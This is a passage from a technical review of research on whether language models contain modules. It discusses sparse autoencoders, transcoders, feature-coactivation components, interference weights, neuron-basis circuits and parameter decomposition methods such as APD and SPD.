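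Another test shuffles edges between the same two layers while roughly preserving each unit's total edge weight. This keeps the graph's sparsity and its shared units but destroys any grouping. If the real graph scores no higher than its shuffled copies, its apparent modules come from those two properties. Filan and colleagues used a cruder shuffle for neurons, which moved individual weights without preserving each unit's total weight.

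The addition task is the closest thing to a planted-module test of LIB, since each frequency should form its own module. Superposition is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because each frequency needs only about two directions and the residual stream has 128 dimensions. Even so, the researchers found clear modules in only one of five networks, after adjusting the resolution.

The result on language models is therefore only weak evidence that they lack modules. Suppose the method finds clear modules in one out of five networks that have them, and never in networks that don't. Someone who thought GPT2-small had a 50% chance of being modular should then lower this to about 44% after a failed search. The one-in-five rate is very rough, and the other four addition networks had less distinct modules rather than none, but the change would also be small for any similar rate.

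## Finding modules among learned features

The local interaction basis cannot return more units than a layer has dimensions, so it cannot separate features in superposition. If that is why it found no modules in language models, searching a larger set of units might succeed. Researchers get such units by training a second network to describe the activations of the first. The main kinds of second network are sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

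### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a layer's activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant vector. Training minimises a loss such as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero strengths),

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately while using few features at a time. The directions can far outnumber the dimensions. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, analysed an autoencoder with 24,576 features for the 768 dimensions of a layer in GPT-2 Small.

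The three features 120 degrees apart in two neurons show how this helps. Suppose an autoencoder reads the activations along these three directions, applies ReLU, and rebuilds the activations from the same directions. If only A is active, the strengths are 1, 0 and 0, and the sum rebuilds the activations exactly. Each feature now has its own node, which two axes could not provide. If A and B are both active, each gets a strength of ½, and the rebuilt vector is only half as long as the original, with the other half left as reconstruction error.

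A transcoder has a similar structure to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it describes a step of the computation rather than the network's state at one point. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes it as a wider, sparsely active replacement for the layer. An SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, so tracing it through an MLP layer requires accounting for the nonlinear function of each one. A transcoder makes this easier by replacing all these neurons with the few features that are active.

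When features are the nodes of a graph, edges can join features that fire together, point in similar directions, have strong weights between them, or influence each other on particular inputs. These choices can give very different graphs.

### Features that fire together

The most direct claim to have found modules among features comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They studied Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google with 26 layers, using SAEs with 16,384 features for each layer of the residual stream. They built a separate graph for each prompt:

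1. Keep every feature that is among the five strongest in its layer at any token of the prompt.
2. Join two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths have a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens.
3. Drop features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, and then any feature with no edges left.
4. Treat each connected piece of the remaining graph, called a component, as a candidate module.

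Each prompt combined a concept with a relation. For example, a prompt might give the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then ask for the capital of China. The first task covered the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries. The second was to translate eleven English words into Spanish, French or German, and the third was to transform eight verbs in five ways, such as giving the past tense or the antonym. The model answered every question correctly.

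The researchers tested each component by setting its features to zero and measuring how much the prediction changed. Usually only two or three components had a large effect. When they removed the China component from the question about its capital, the probability of "Beijing" fell sharply from 97% and the model predicted other capitals, led by Madrid at 39%. When they removed the capital component instead, the top predictions included "the", "China" and "Beijing", all at low probabilities.

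The researchers chose the components for each concept and relation by hand. They couldn't rely on existing descriptions of the features, because none of the components from prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain. For countries, they relied on what happened when components were removed. For words and verbs, no single component was enough, so they merged several. The components were fairly consistent across prompts, and the main China components from the capital and currency questions were identical.

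They then tried to change the model's answers on prompts with a different wording. They switched off the component for something in the prompt and amplified the component for something else. With China off and Nigeria amplified, the model answered a question about China's language with "English", Nigeria's official language. This table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended answer:

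| Task | Swap the concept | Swap the relation | Swap both | Expected for both if the swaps fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

The last column multiplies the first two rates, which gives the success rate expected for the double swap if the two components did not disturb each other. For country facts, the double swap works about that often, which is the best evidence in the study that the components for countries and facts are separate. The evidence is weaker for translation, and for verbs the method often fails outright. Swapping in a synonym or antonym relation never worked. When the researchers steered the model towards the verb "sink" in questions about the past tense, it produced "sought" and "slid", so that component may represent words beginning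 with s.

Components also worked better than single features. When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential feature of each component for country facts, the success rates were 83%, 83% and 75%. They conclude that the model spreads each concept over a group of features. However, most of the effect comes from one feature, and the others in the group may do the same thing. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so SAEs in neighbouring layers may find the same feature, and a component that spans twenty layers could consist largely of copies of it.

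The way the edges work makes this more likely. Suppose several features fire only on the token "China". Their strengths are perfectly correlated across the prompt, whether or not any of them influences another. This could also explain why eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer, where the model has little more to work with than the word itself. (The relation components mostly lie in the last half or quarter of the layers.)

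The graph can't show that the components interact weakly with one another, because connected pieces have no edges between them by definition. If there are k equal pieces, Q is 1 − 1/k however the network works. To test separation, Deng and colleagues removed components and asked the model about other things. Removing country components left accuracy at about 100% on other country questions and 93% on translation. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because the features fire on at most 1% of ordinary tokens. Most of them are probably silent on an unrelated prompt, and switching off a silent feature changes nothing. The verb components failed even this test, since removing them lowered accuracy on the three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

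### Lobes of features

A second approach uses the features' directions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether features that fire together also point in similar directions, much as brain cells with related functions often lie close together. They used about 16,000 SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

They first ignored the directions and counted how often each pair of features fired within the same block of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. They converted these counts into several measures of association. The one that best matched the geometry was the phi coefficient,

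φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁m₀n₁n₀),

where m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, m₀₀ the number in which neither does, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only the first or only the second does. Under the root, m₁ and m₀ count the blocks with and without the first feature, and n₁ and n₀ do the same for the second. If two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks, chance would put them together in 10, which gives φ = 0. If they fire together in 50, φ is 0.44.

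Spectral clustering of these scores produced groups that the researchers call lobes. With two lobes, one was mainly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

Two tests then compared the lobes with the geometry of the feature directions. The first clustered the features again, this time by the angles between their directions, and measured how much a feature's group in one clustering reveals about its group in the other. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for randomly shuffled labels. The second trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features held out from training, it outperformed classifiers given random directions by 74 standard deviations.

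These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how separate the lobes are. With thousands of features, even a modest association can be many standard deviations from zero. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that the features have no geometric organisation at all.

Features from the same lobe tend to point in similar directions. This is surprising because superposition works best when overlapping features are rarely active together, which should spread features from the same lobe apart. The finding weakens the earlier argument that overlaps should occur mainly between modules, and if it holds generally, superposition might blur modules less than that argument suggests. But the similarity could also arise because an autoencoder may split one feature into several similar ones, which would fire in similar documents and point in similar directions.

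Features can fire together or point in similar directions without interacting. The features in these lobes all come from one layer, so they cannot feed into one another. Code features may fire together only because the text is code, just as similar inputs activated similar neurons in the untrained copy of Mistral. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Trees Are Not Enough* that both kinds of similarity can create false relations between features. They look for broad features that contain narrower ones, and accept a relation only if the narrower feature improves the reconstruction beyond what the broad ones already provide. Nobody seems to have applied a similar check to the lobes.

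The grouping also changes with the measure of similarity. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues divided 2,048 features of GPT-2 Small into ten clusters using three different measures. When they compared the features' directions, no cluster consisted mainly of features for alphabetic text. Such clusters appeared when they compared which tokens occurred together around each feature's strong activations. A simple count of each feature's most common tokens gave the groups that best matched simple token types overall. The texts were artificial, so the particular clusters may not matter much, but the three measures did not all recover a single natural grouping.

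### Connections calculated from the weights

Weights come closer to the definition of a module, because they describe how one feature can affect another. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a feature consists of two vectors. The encoder uses one to read the activations, and the decoder writes along the other. If feature i writes along dᵢ into the residual stream and feature j in a later layer reads with eⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j's input is

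fᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ).

Researchers call the dot product a virtual weight. Unlike the strength fᵢ, it does not change with the input, so they can calculate it without running the model. Transcoders make this calculation useful for tracing circuits, because each transcoder feature reads from an MLP layer's input and writes to its output.

Attention needs a different formula, since it depends on a pair of features at two positions. Liu and Deng pass each feature's written direction through an attention head's query and key matrices to get vectors qᵢ and kⱼ. The score

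qᵢ · kⱼ / √(dimensions of the head)

estimates how strongly a position with feature i attends to a position with feature j. They used these scores to pick out features that focus their attention on a few others, and features that receive strong attention from many.

The study tested the predictions in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by removing a chosen feature where it fired and comparing the result with the removal of a similar but unselected feature. Removing the chosen "query" features typically changed attention in the predicted head 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the comparison features, depending on the model and layer. For the features that receive attention, the range was 9 to 37 times. So at least the most extreme scores predict real effects. Most features specialized in only a few heads, which suggests that a graph with one edge per pair, pooled over all heads, could hide a lot of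 structure. The study did not search for modules.

The main problem with weights is interference. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions must overlap, so most virtual weights are nonzero, even between unrelated features. Suppose a network passes features A, B and C through two neurons to three separate outputs, using directions 120 degrees apart. The task consists of three separate chains, for which Q is 0.67. But the virtual weight from A to its own output is 1, and its weights to the other two outputs are −½. Including these extra edges lowers Q for the same three groups to 0.17, even though ReLU removes their effect when only one feature is active.

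*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) discusses several ways to define interference weights. One is to compare the network with an ideal larger one that has room for every feature. Another is to remove a weight and count it as interference if the loss doesn't rise.

One of their small networks would make a good test of module searches. It squeezes 128 features into 16 dimensions. About 200 of the 16,384 possible connections are real, and these form eight separate blocks. In the trained network, real and interference weights overlap in size, so no threshold on size can separate them. The researchers chose the blocks to get a realistic mixture of weights and did not try to recover them as modules. They found that retraining a simpler network from a different random seed reproduced the real weights but not the interference. Retraining could therefore help filter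 out interference if the features of the two networks can be matched.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million virtual weights in total.

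Some of the largest weights make no sense. For example, the direct path from the token "IN" most strongly favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The mistake does little harm because other paths outweigh it. In another case, two sets of large weights gave a feature information about its position in the text, but their effects nearly cancelled. A clustering algorithm would count both sets as strong connections.

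To deal with this, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight changes the model's output on real text and removed those with the least effect. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. This worked much better than removing the smallest weights, so it is probably worth filtering a weight graph this way before clustering it.

The result is still dense, since 15% of the virtual weights is about 50 million, some 17 times the number of parameters in the original network. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights helped on average, but about 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the benefit. With LIB, researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in GPT2-small for the same increase in loss. The networks and the edges differ too much for a proper comparison, but having more units than dimensions did not obviously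 make the graph sparser. Turner and colleagues suspect that the solution is a better basis rather than a better way to choose weights.

### Influence on particular inputs

Attribution graphs avoid much of the interference by describing one prompt at a time. Their nodes are the transcoder features active on the prompt, and each edge's value is the strength of the sending feature times its weight to the receiving one. If two features never fire on the same prompt, the weight between them never appears in a graph, however large it is. Olah and colleagues say avoiding interference was their main reason for studying these graphs.

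Deng and colleagues note that a graph for one prompt can still contain hundreds of densely connected nodes. Researchers have usually sorted these by hand into groups called supernodes. *ADAG* (2026) automates this step. Over a set of related prompts, it measures how similar two units are in what drives them and in what they contribute to the output. It treats negative similarities as zero and combines the two values with a harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. It then uses spectral clustering to form the groups.

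This is a sensible response to the finding by Lange and colleagues that neurons with similar inputs often have different effects on the output. But a supernode groups units that play the same role, and these may have no edges between them, so it isn't a module in the usual sense. The modules could instead be chains of supernodes that pass information to one another. *ADAG* also leaves open what makes a good supernode, and it scores clusters by how similar their members are, not by how little the clusters interact with the rest of the network.

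Nobody seems to have published a modularity score (Q) for a graph of SAE or transcoder features. The nearest recent result is for attention heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links two of GPT-2's 144 heads if its analysis selects at least one of three channels between them. The main connected part has 133 heads and 717 links. The division shown in the paper has five groups and a Q of 0.283. Across ten random seeds, Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285.

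A random graph of this size would score about 0.27 by the rough formula from Guimerà and colleagues, so these scores alone are hardly evidence of modules. It is more encouraging that the groups were mostly the same in all ten runs, and that all five induction heads, which help the model continue repeated sequences, were always grouped together. But finding modules of heads would not answer the question about features.

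Jacobian sparse autoencoders, the method of Farnik and colleagues, use derivatives to measure how features influence each other, and are trained to encourage sparse influence. For each input, the method calculates the derivative of every active output feature of an MLP layer with respect to every active input feature, and penalises the sum of the absolute values. This is practical because few features are active at once. If 32 are active on each side, the method calculates 1,024 derivatives, rather than one for each of the roughly 268 million possible pairs between two dictionaries of 16,384 features.

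This method selects features partly for their simple interactions, whereas an ordinary SAE selects them only for how well they reconstruct the activations. The approach is close to LIB, but without the limit on the number of units. The penalty applies within one MLP layer, so a search for modules across the network would also have to connect features through attention and the residual stream. Training also favors sparse interactions, so some of the sparsity comes from the method itself. A search for modules would therefore need the same comparison with randomly weighted models that Farnik and colleagues made for sparsity.

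### How much the dictionary matters

Any module found among learned features depends on the dictionary they come from. Larger dictionaries often split a broad feature into several narrow ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that individual SAE features may not be the most natural units, and that there may be no single right scale.

Splitting can change Q even if the network stays the same. Two separate chains, each with one feature between an input and an output, have a Q of 0.5 if all edges are equally strong. Suppose a larger dictionary splits the middle feature of the first chain into ten features that fire in different contexts, each with edges as strong as the original's. The first chain now has 20 of the 22 edges, and Q falls to 0.17. Weighting each edge by how often its feature fires would reduce this distortion but not remove it.

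Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights also find partly different features. Modules that reappear across several seeds and dictionary sizes would be much more convincing than modules from one dictionary. One would have to compare the modules by what they do, since their features would not match exactly.

The type of dictionary also matters, and a module's success in one doesn't guarantee success in another. When Deng and colleagues repeated the translation task with transcoders for the same model, their components changed the answer as intended only about 27% of the time, far less often than with SAEs. Part of the reason may be that a transcoder feature covers only what one MLP layer adds, while an SAE feature covers everything in the residual stream at that point. Switching off a transcoder feature therefore leaves any copies from earlier layers in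 place. Deng and colleagues also call this test a proof of concept, so a better choice of components might help.

Every dictionary also leaves out some of the model's computation. In their main experiments, Deng and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction at each layer where they changed features, so the test excluded whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Two modules that appear separate could be connected through that missing part. Turner and colleagues instead add the transcoder's error back, so their expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. This preserves the computation but doesn't show which features or modules the error belongs to.

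The features that Deng and colleagues removed for firing too often are a similar problem. In preliminary experiments, switching such features off made the model's output incoherent, so they clearly matter. They may connect many of the components, as the position units connected the LIB graph.

The modules also cover very little of the network. The components for translating "love" have at most about 70 features each, while the dictionaries for all 26 layers contain about 426,000. The researchers selected the prompts and then the components, and both choices favour groups with a clear meaning. The results are good evidence that some parts of the model's knowledge about countries can be changed separately, but they don't show that the remaining features fall into modules as well. A stronger test would be to build modules from varied text and count how many new prompts they explain, as Shilov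 and colleagues did for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Comparing features with neurons

No study seems to have compared the modularity of the same network in neurons and in learned features. Existing results can't fill this gap, because they use different models, edges and tests. For example, a high success rate for changing facts about countries in Gemma is weak evidence about whether its features are more modular than its neurons, since nobody ran the same procedure on both.

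The one-layer transformer of Turner and colleagues would be a convenient place to start comparing neurons with features. Its MLP layer has 1,024 neurons, and the transcoder describes the same layer with 4,096 features. One could build a graph for each version, with weights connecting the neurons or features to the input tokens and possible outputs, then remove the weights with the least effect until both versions lose the same amount of accuracy, and search each graph for modules. Because the graphs would differ in size and density, the fair comparison would be how much more modular each is than shuffled copies of itself. If the features did no better, neurons would be the simpler choice, as they need no dictionary and leave no reconstruction error.

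## Circuits that are sparse in neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons or learned features it takes to account for a language model's behaviour on a task. Neurons did about as well as the features of sparse autoencoders. This is the strongest recent case for using neurons as units, but it is evidence about sparsity, and a small circuit is not necessarily a module.

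### Finding and scoring a circuit

The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher score than "has". The measure m is the difference between its scores for the right and wrong verb forms. Each sentence x has a partner x′ with the subject switched between singular and plural. For each of four sentence templates, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 new pairs to test it.

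They ranked the neurons in the MLP layers with a rule called relevance patching (RelP). The attribution of a neuron with activation v is the average over pairs of

(v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v.

RelP takes the derivative in a simplified copy of the model that fixes the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and part of the activation function at their values on x. Each neuron's activation in Llama is a product of two quantities, and multiplying by plain derivatives would count this product twice, so RelP halves the derivative. Integrated gradients also avoids the double counting but needs several backward passes instead of one.

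A circuit consists of the neurons with the highest attributions. (A neuron counts separately at each position in the text.) To score a circuit, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m(nothing) is the result with all the neurons at their averages. If m is 5 for the intact model, 1 with nothing left and 4.6 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is 0.9. A second score, completeness, averages out the circuit and keeps everything else. It should be close to zero, because removing a complete circuit leaves nothing that can do the task. The attention layers keep working throughout, so both scores cover only what the MLP neurons contribute.

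With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and a circuit on the order of 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb. Circuits made of features from autoencoders trained on the same layers' outputs had to be about the same size. In the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons also came close to autoencoder features.

### Why earlier comparisons favoured features

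Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons had looked worse. Earlier studies had usually represented the neuron basis by an MLP layer's outputs instead of the activations inside it. Unlike the activations, the outputs have no privileged basis. One active neuron typically changes thousands of output coordinates slightly, so a circuit needs many coordinates to capture what one neuron does. Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

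The other reason is the attribution method. Integrated gradients is noisy in deep networks, and with it, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of features. RelP closed this gap by improving the ranking of neurons a lot and that of autoencoder features only slightly. Such comparisons therefore depend partly on the attribution method.

The result is less surprising given that the neurons' output directions are already overcomplete, like an autoencoder's dictionary. Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions.

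The circuits are much less sparse in edges than in neurons. When the researchers removed edges as well as neurons, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.8. That is about 100 edges per neuron, so a person couldn't read the graph even for this simple task.

### From Dallas to Austin

For the second test, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high attributions, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted those by hand into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work had found the same six groups among transcoder features in a different model.

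To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. On 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

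These tests show that small groups of neurons can control separate steps of the reasoning. They are weaker evidence that the groups are separate from the rest of the network, because the researchers chose the neurons and the factors by hand. Some neurons have broader roles than their group's name suggests. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds mainly to words ending in "un". The researchers also removed 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. Removing them makes a circuit easier to read, but a search for modules would have to account for them.

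### Two small circuits without a partition

Suppose the circuit for one task has 80 neurons, 40 in each of two neighbouring layers, and each of the 40 in the first layer feeds all 40 in the second. A second task has a circuit of the same shape. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, each circuit contains less than 0.02% of the neurons, so both are very sparse.

If the circuits share no neurons, each can be its own group, and Q is 0.5. If they share 20 neurons in each layer and all edges are equally strong, any partition that keeps both circuits whole has to put all 120 neurons into one group, which gives a Q of zero. Keeping the first circuit whole and grouping the rest of the second separately gives 0.12. Dividing the shared neurons equally between two groups gives 0.14 but cuts both circuits.

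With more tasks, the problem can spread. If a third circuit shares neurons with the second, it has to join the same group, even if it has nothing in common with the first. Chains of overlapping circuits could merge the whole network into one group, even though each circuit is tiny.

However, shared neurons don't always count against modules. The "Texas" neurons might also help answer questions about the state's governor, and they could still be a module if they worked as a unit and interacted weakly with everything else. If the network has modules, tasks should share neurons in whole blocks, so when two neurons are in the circuit for one task, the circuits for other tasks should usually include both or neither.

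### Neurons that fire together

An older line of work looked for such blocks by grouping neurons that are active on the same inputs. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) observed that few neurons are active at once in T5, a family of language models with ReLU layers. In a version with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the neurons. The researchers split each MLP layer into groups of 32 neurons that often fire together, then trained a small network to choose which groups to run on each input. Such groups are called experts, after mixture-of-experts models, which have them by design.

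This table gives the accuracy of the 700-million-parameter model when it used only 20% of the neurons in each MLP layer:

| Groups | Sentiment | Inference between sentences | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Neurons that fire together | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Random groups | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |

The groups lost little accuracy, but random groups did nearly as well. When the researchers chose the best experts by looking at the actual activations, random groups came within 2.2 percentage points of the full model's accuracy. Most of the result therefore comes from sparse activity, and the grouping adds a little. Some experts ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%.

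In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether experts of this kind specialise. They divided each layer of T5 into 16 experts and found the neurons that best predicted each of 576 narrow properties, such as the sense of a word or the truth of a certain kind of fact. For facts, these neurons were unusually concentrated in 21% of the experts, compared with 6% of random groups. For language tasks such as judging sentiment, the figures were 12% and under 1%. The specialised neurons also overlapped far more in trained models than in untrained ones, so similar inputs alone don't explain the pattern.

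Disrupting about 3% of the experts made T5 perform no better than guessing. The researchers had chosen those experts for their importance to four datasets together, and disrupting them also hurt performance on five datasets not used in the selection. This suggests that the experts are important, but not that each has a separate function.

Later studies found similar patterns. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023) found that different tasks used different experts, but all eight tasks often used the same one as well. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used independent component analysis, a technique borrowed from brain imaging, to find sets of neurons that are consistently active together. These sets can overlap, which is more realistic than a partition but makes it harder to say where one module ends.

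### Overlap across many tasks

A more direct test is to find circuits for many tasks and compare their overlap with chance. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) notes that two random circuits that each contain 5% of a model's parameters share 5% of their parameters on average. The circuits it found for different datasets shared 13% to 18%. High overlap doesn't guarantee a shared function, though. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting strings had some of the highest overlaps, but did worse than other circuits on tasks they were not built for.

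In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for six tasks in five models. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. When the units were neurons, removing the task's own circuit did far more damage, and circuits overlapped only between closely related tasks.

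But the neurons varied from one example to the next. For each example, Li and Subramani kept the 10% of neurons with the highest attributions. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. The agreement circuits may therefore be small partly because the sentences used to find them all follow the same template.

This variation doesn't rule out modules, because different examples might use different parts of the same module. Arora and colleagues found neurons that contribute to addition mainly when the answer ends in a certain digit, such as 7. Sums with different last digits use different neurons of this kind, but those neurons could all belong to one addition module.

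A more serious problem is that which neurons are in the circuit depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani compared RelP with a version of integrated gradients on the same task. Of the neurons in either method's circuit, only 16% were in both. Any claim about modules should therefore hold for several methods.

In the largest test so far, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks came from language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions. The average overlap between these sets was 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. When they clustered the tasks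 by overlap alone, the clusters largely matched the four domains.

They also replaced the neurons' activations with those from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks from the same domain, compared with 2.5% on tasks from different domains. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average activations gave similar results. Shared vocabulary could explain some of the overlap, but in GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, only language separated from the other domains. This is good evidence that the most influential neurons specialise by broad domain.

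This isn't yet evidence that the network is partitioned. Even tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as chance predicts, since two random sets of 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.05%, while tasks from the same domain typically share less than a quarter of their neurons. Also, 46 circuits of this size can cover at most 4.6% of a model's neurons.

The method probably also understates how much the tasks share. Han and colleagues compared pairs of problems that differ in one relevant detail. A neuron with the same activation on both problems gets an attribution of zero, however much the model's performance depends on it. The method is therefore likely to miss neurons that do general work for every task.

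A stronger test would cluster the neurons rather than the tasks. Researchers could record which circuits each neuron belongs to and check whether neurons fall into blocks that appear in the same circuits. As a baseline, they could shuffle the memberships while preserving the size of each circuit and the number of circuits each neuron belongs to. They would then have to measure the edges between blocks, because neurons that serve different tasks can still interact strongly. RelP can estimate these edges, but nobody seems to have used it to check whether language neurons interact less with reasoning neurons than with one another.

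## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Neurons and learned features describe a layer's activations, which are the results of a computation. The weights determine that computation, so researchers can also look for its parts by splitting the weights. Some of the LIB researchers later took up this approach.

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of components:

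θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, though most entries can be zero. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) require that the components add up to the original weights, that the network need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each be simple. A simple component involves few layers, and its matrices have low rank, so they read from few independent directions. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as one component.

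For example, a network might use weights scattered over many neurons and layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. These weights would still form a single vector, and subtracting it should change the output only on inputs where the network uses that fact.

### Shared neurons but separate terms

Splitting the weights suits circuits in superposition, as the example of six circuits on four neurons shows. The weights from the six inputs to the four neurons form a matrix with one column per circuit. This matrix is the sum of six matrices, each containing one circuit's two weights and zeros elsewhere.

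Switching off neurons A and B to remove circuit AB also breaks four other circuits. If we subtract AB's matrix instead, A and B still respond to their other inputs, and the other five circuits work as before. Neuron A appears in three of the six matrices, but the matrices are still separate.

Singular value decomposition also writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms, but it never gives more terms than the matrix's rank, which is four here. Parameter decomposition can give more, but infinitely many sums produce the same matrix. Requiring that each input need few components favours the six circuits, because the network needs only AB's term when only AB is active.

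### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues called their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It uses derivatives to estimate how much each component affects the output on each input. It then keeps the components with the largest estimates, about k per input, and runs the network with only their sum as its weights. Training minimises three losses:

- the squared difference between the sum of all the components and the original weights;
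- the difference between the output with the selected components and the original output;
- a penalty on the singular values of the selected components' matrices, which favours low rank.

The first test was the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, with five features in two dimensions or 40 in ten. Each component should match one column of the weight matrix. The average cosine similarity between components and columns was above 0.99, though the components were 6 to 11% too short.

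The second test was the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs. APD found a component for each input, even though the inputs share neurons. The researchers then removed half of the components at random. The output changed little if the components for the active inputs remained, but the error rose sharply if they were among those removed. Some components also did part of the work for a second input. (This network probably doesn't compute in superposition, as later work showed, so the test shows only that APD can separate functions that share neurons.)

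APD was impractical for larger networks because each component takes as much memory as the whole network. Its results also depended heavily on k, and derivatives can give inaccurate estimates of the effect of removing a component.

### Random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces of the form uvᵀ. Each piece takes the dot product of the activations with v and multiplies u by the result. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, storing a piece takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for a full matrix. There can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions.

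The method, SPD, also trains small networks to predict the importance g of every piece on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, it multiplies each piece by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while the mask of a piece with an importance of 0 can take any value from 0 to 1. One loss keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights. Two more keep the output the same under random masks, either in all layers together or in one layer at a time. The fourth pushes the importances towards zero. A piece can therefore have low importance only if the network works almost equally well whatever its mask.

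Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that removed all the unimportant pieces together could wrongly treat both as unimportant. If random masks scale them by 0.9 and 0.2 instead, they add 4.5 and −1, an error of 3.5. The masks also rule out a lookup table, in which each training input has an invented component that produces the right output. The masks would partly switch on the components invented for other inputs, which would make the output wrong.

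SPD matched the columns of the toy models almost perfectly in both direction and length. It was also more accurate than APD on the network with 100 inputs, but the two methods disagreed about that network's structure. Both split the neurons' incoming weights by input. APD split the outgoing weights into roughly one component per input, whereas SPD found 50 pieces that the network needed for every input, which together form one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect, but they now believe SPD's and attribute APD's to a poor choice of k.

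This disagreement would completely change a modularity score, even though the network's weights are the same. As in the earlier table of sparse graphs, Q is 0.99 if each of the 100 incoming parts feeds its own outgoing part and zero if they all feed one shared component.

### Results on language models

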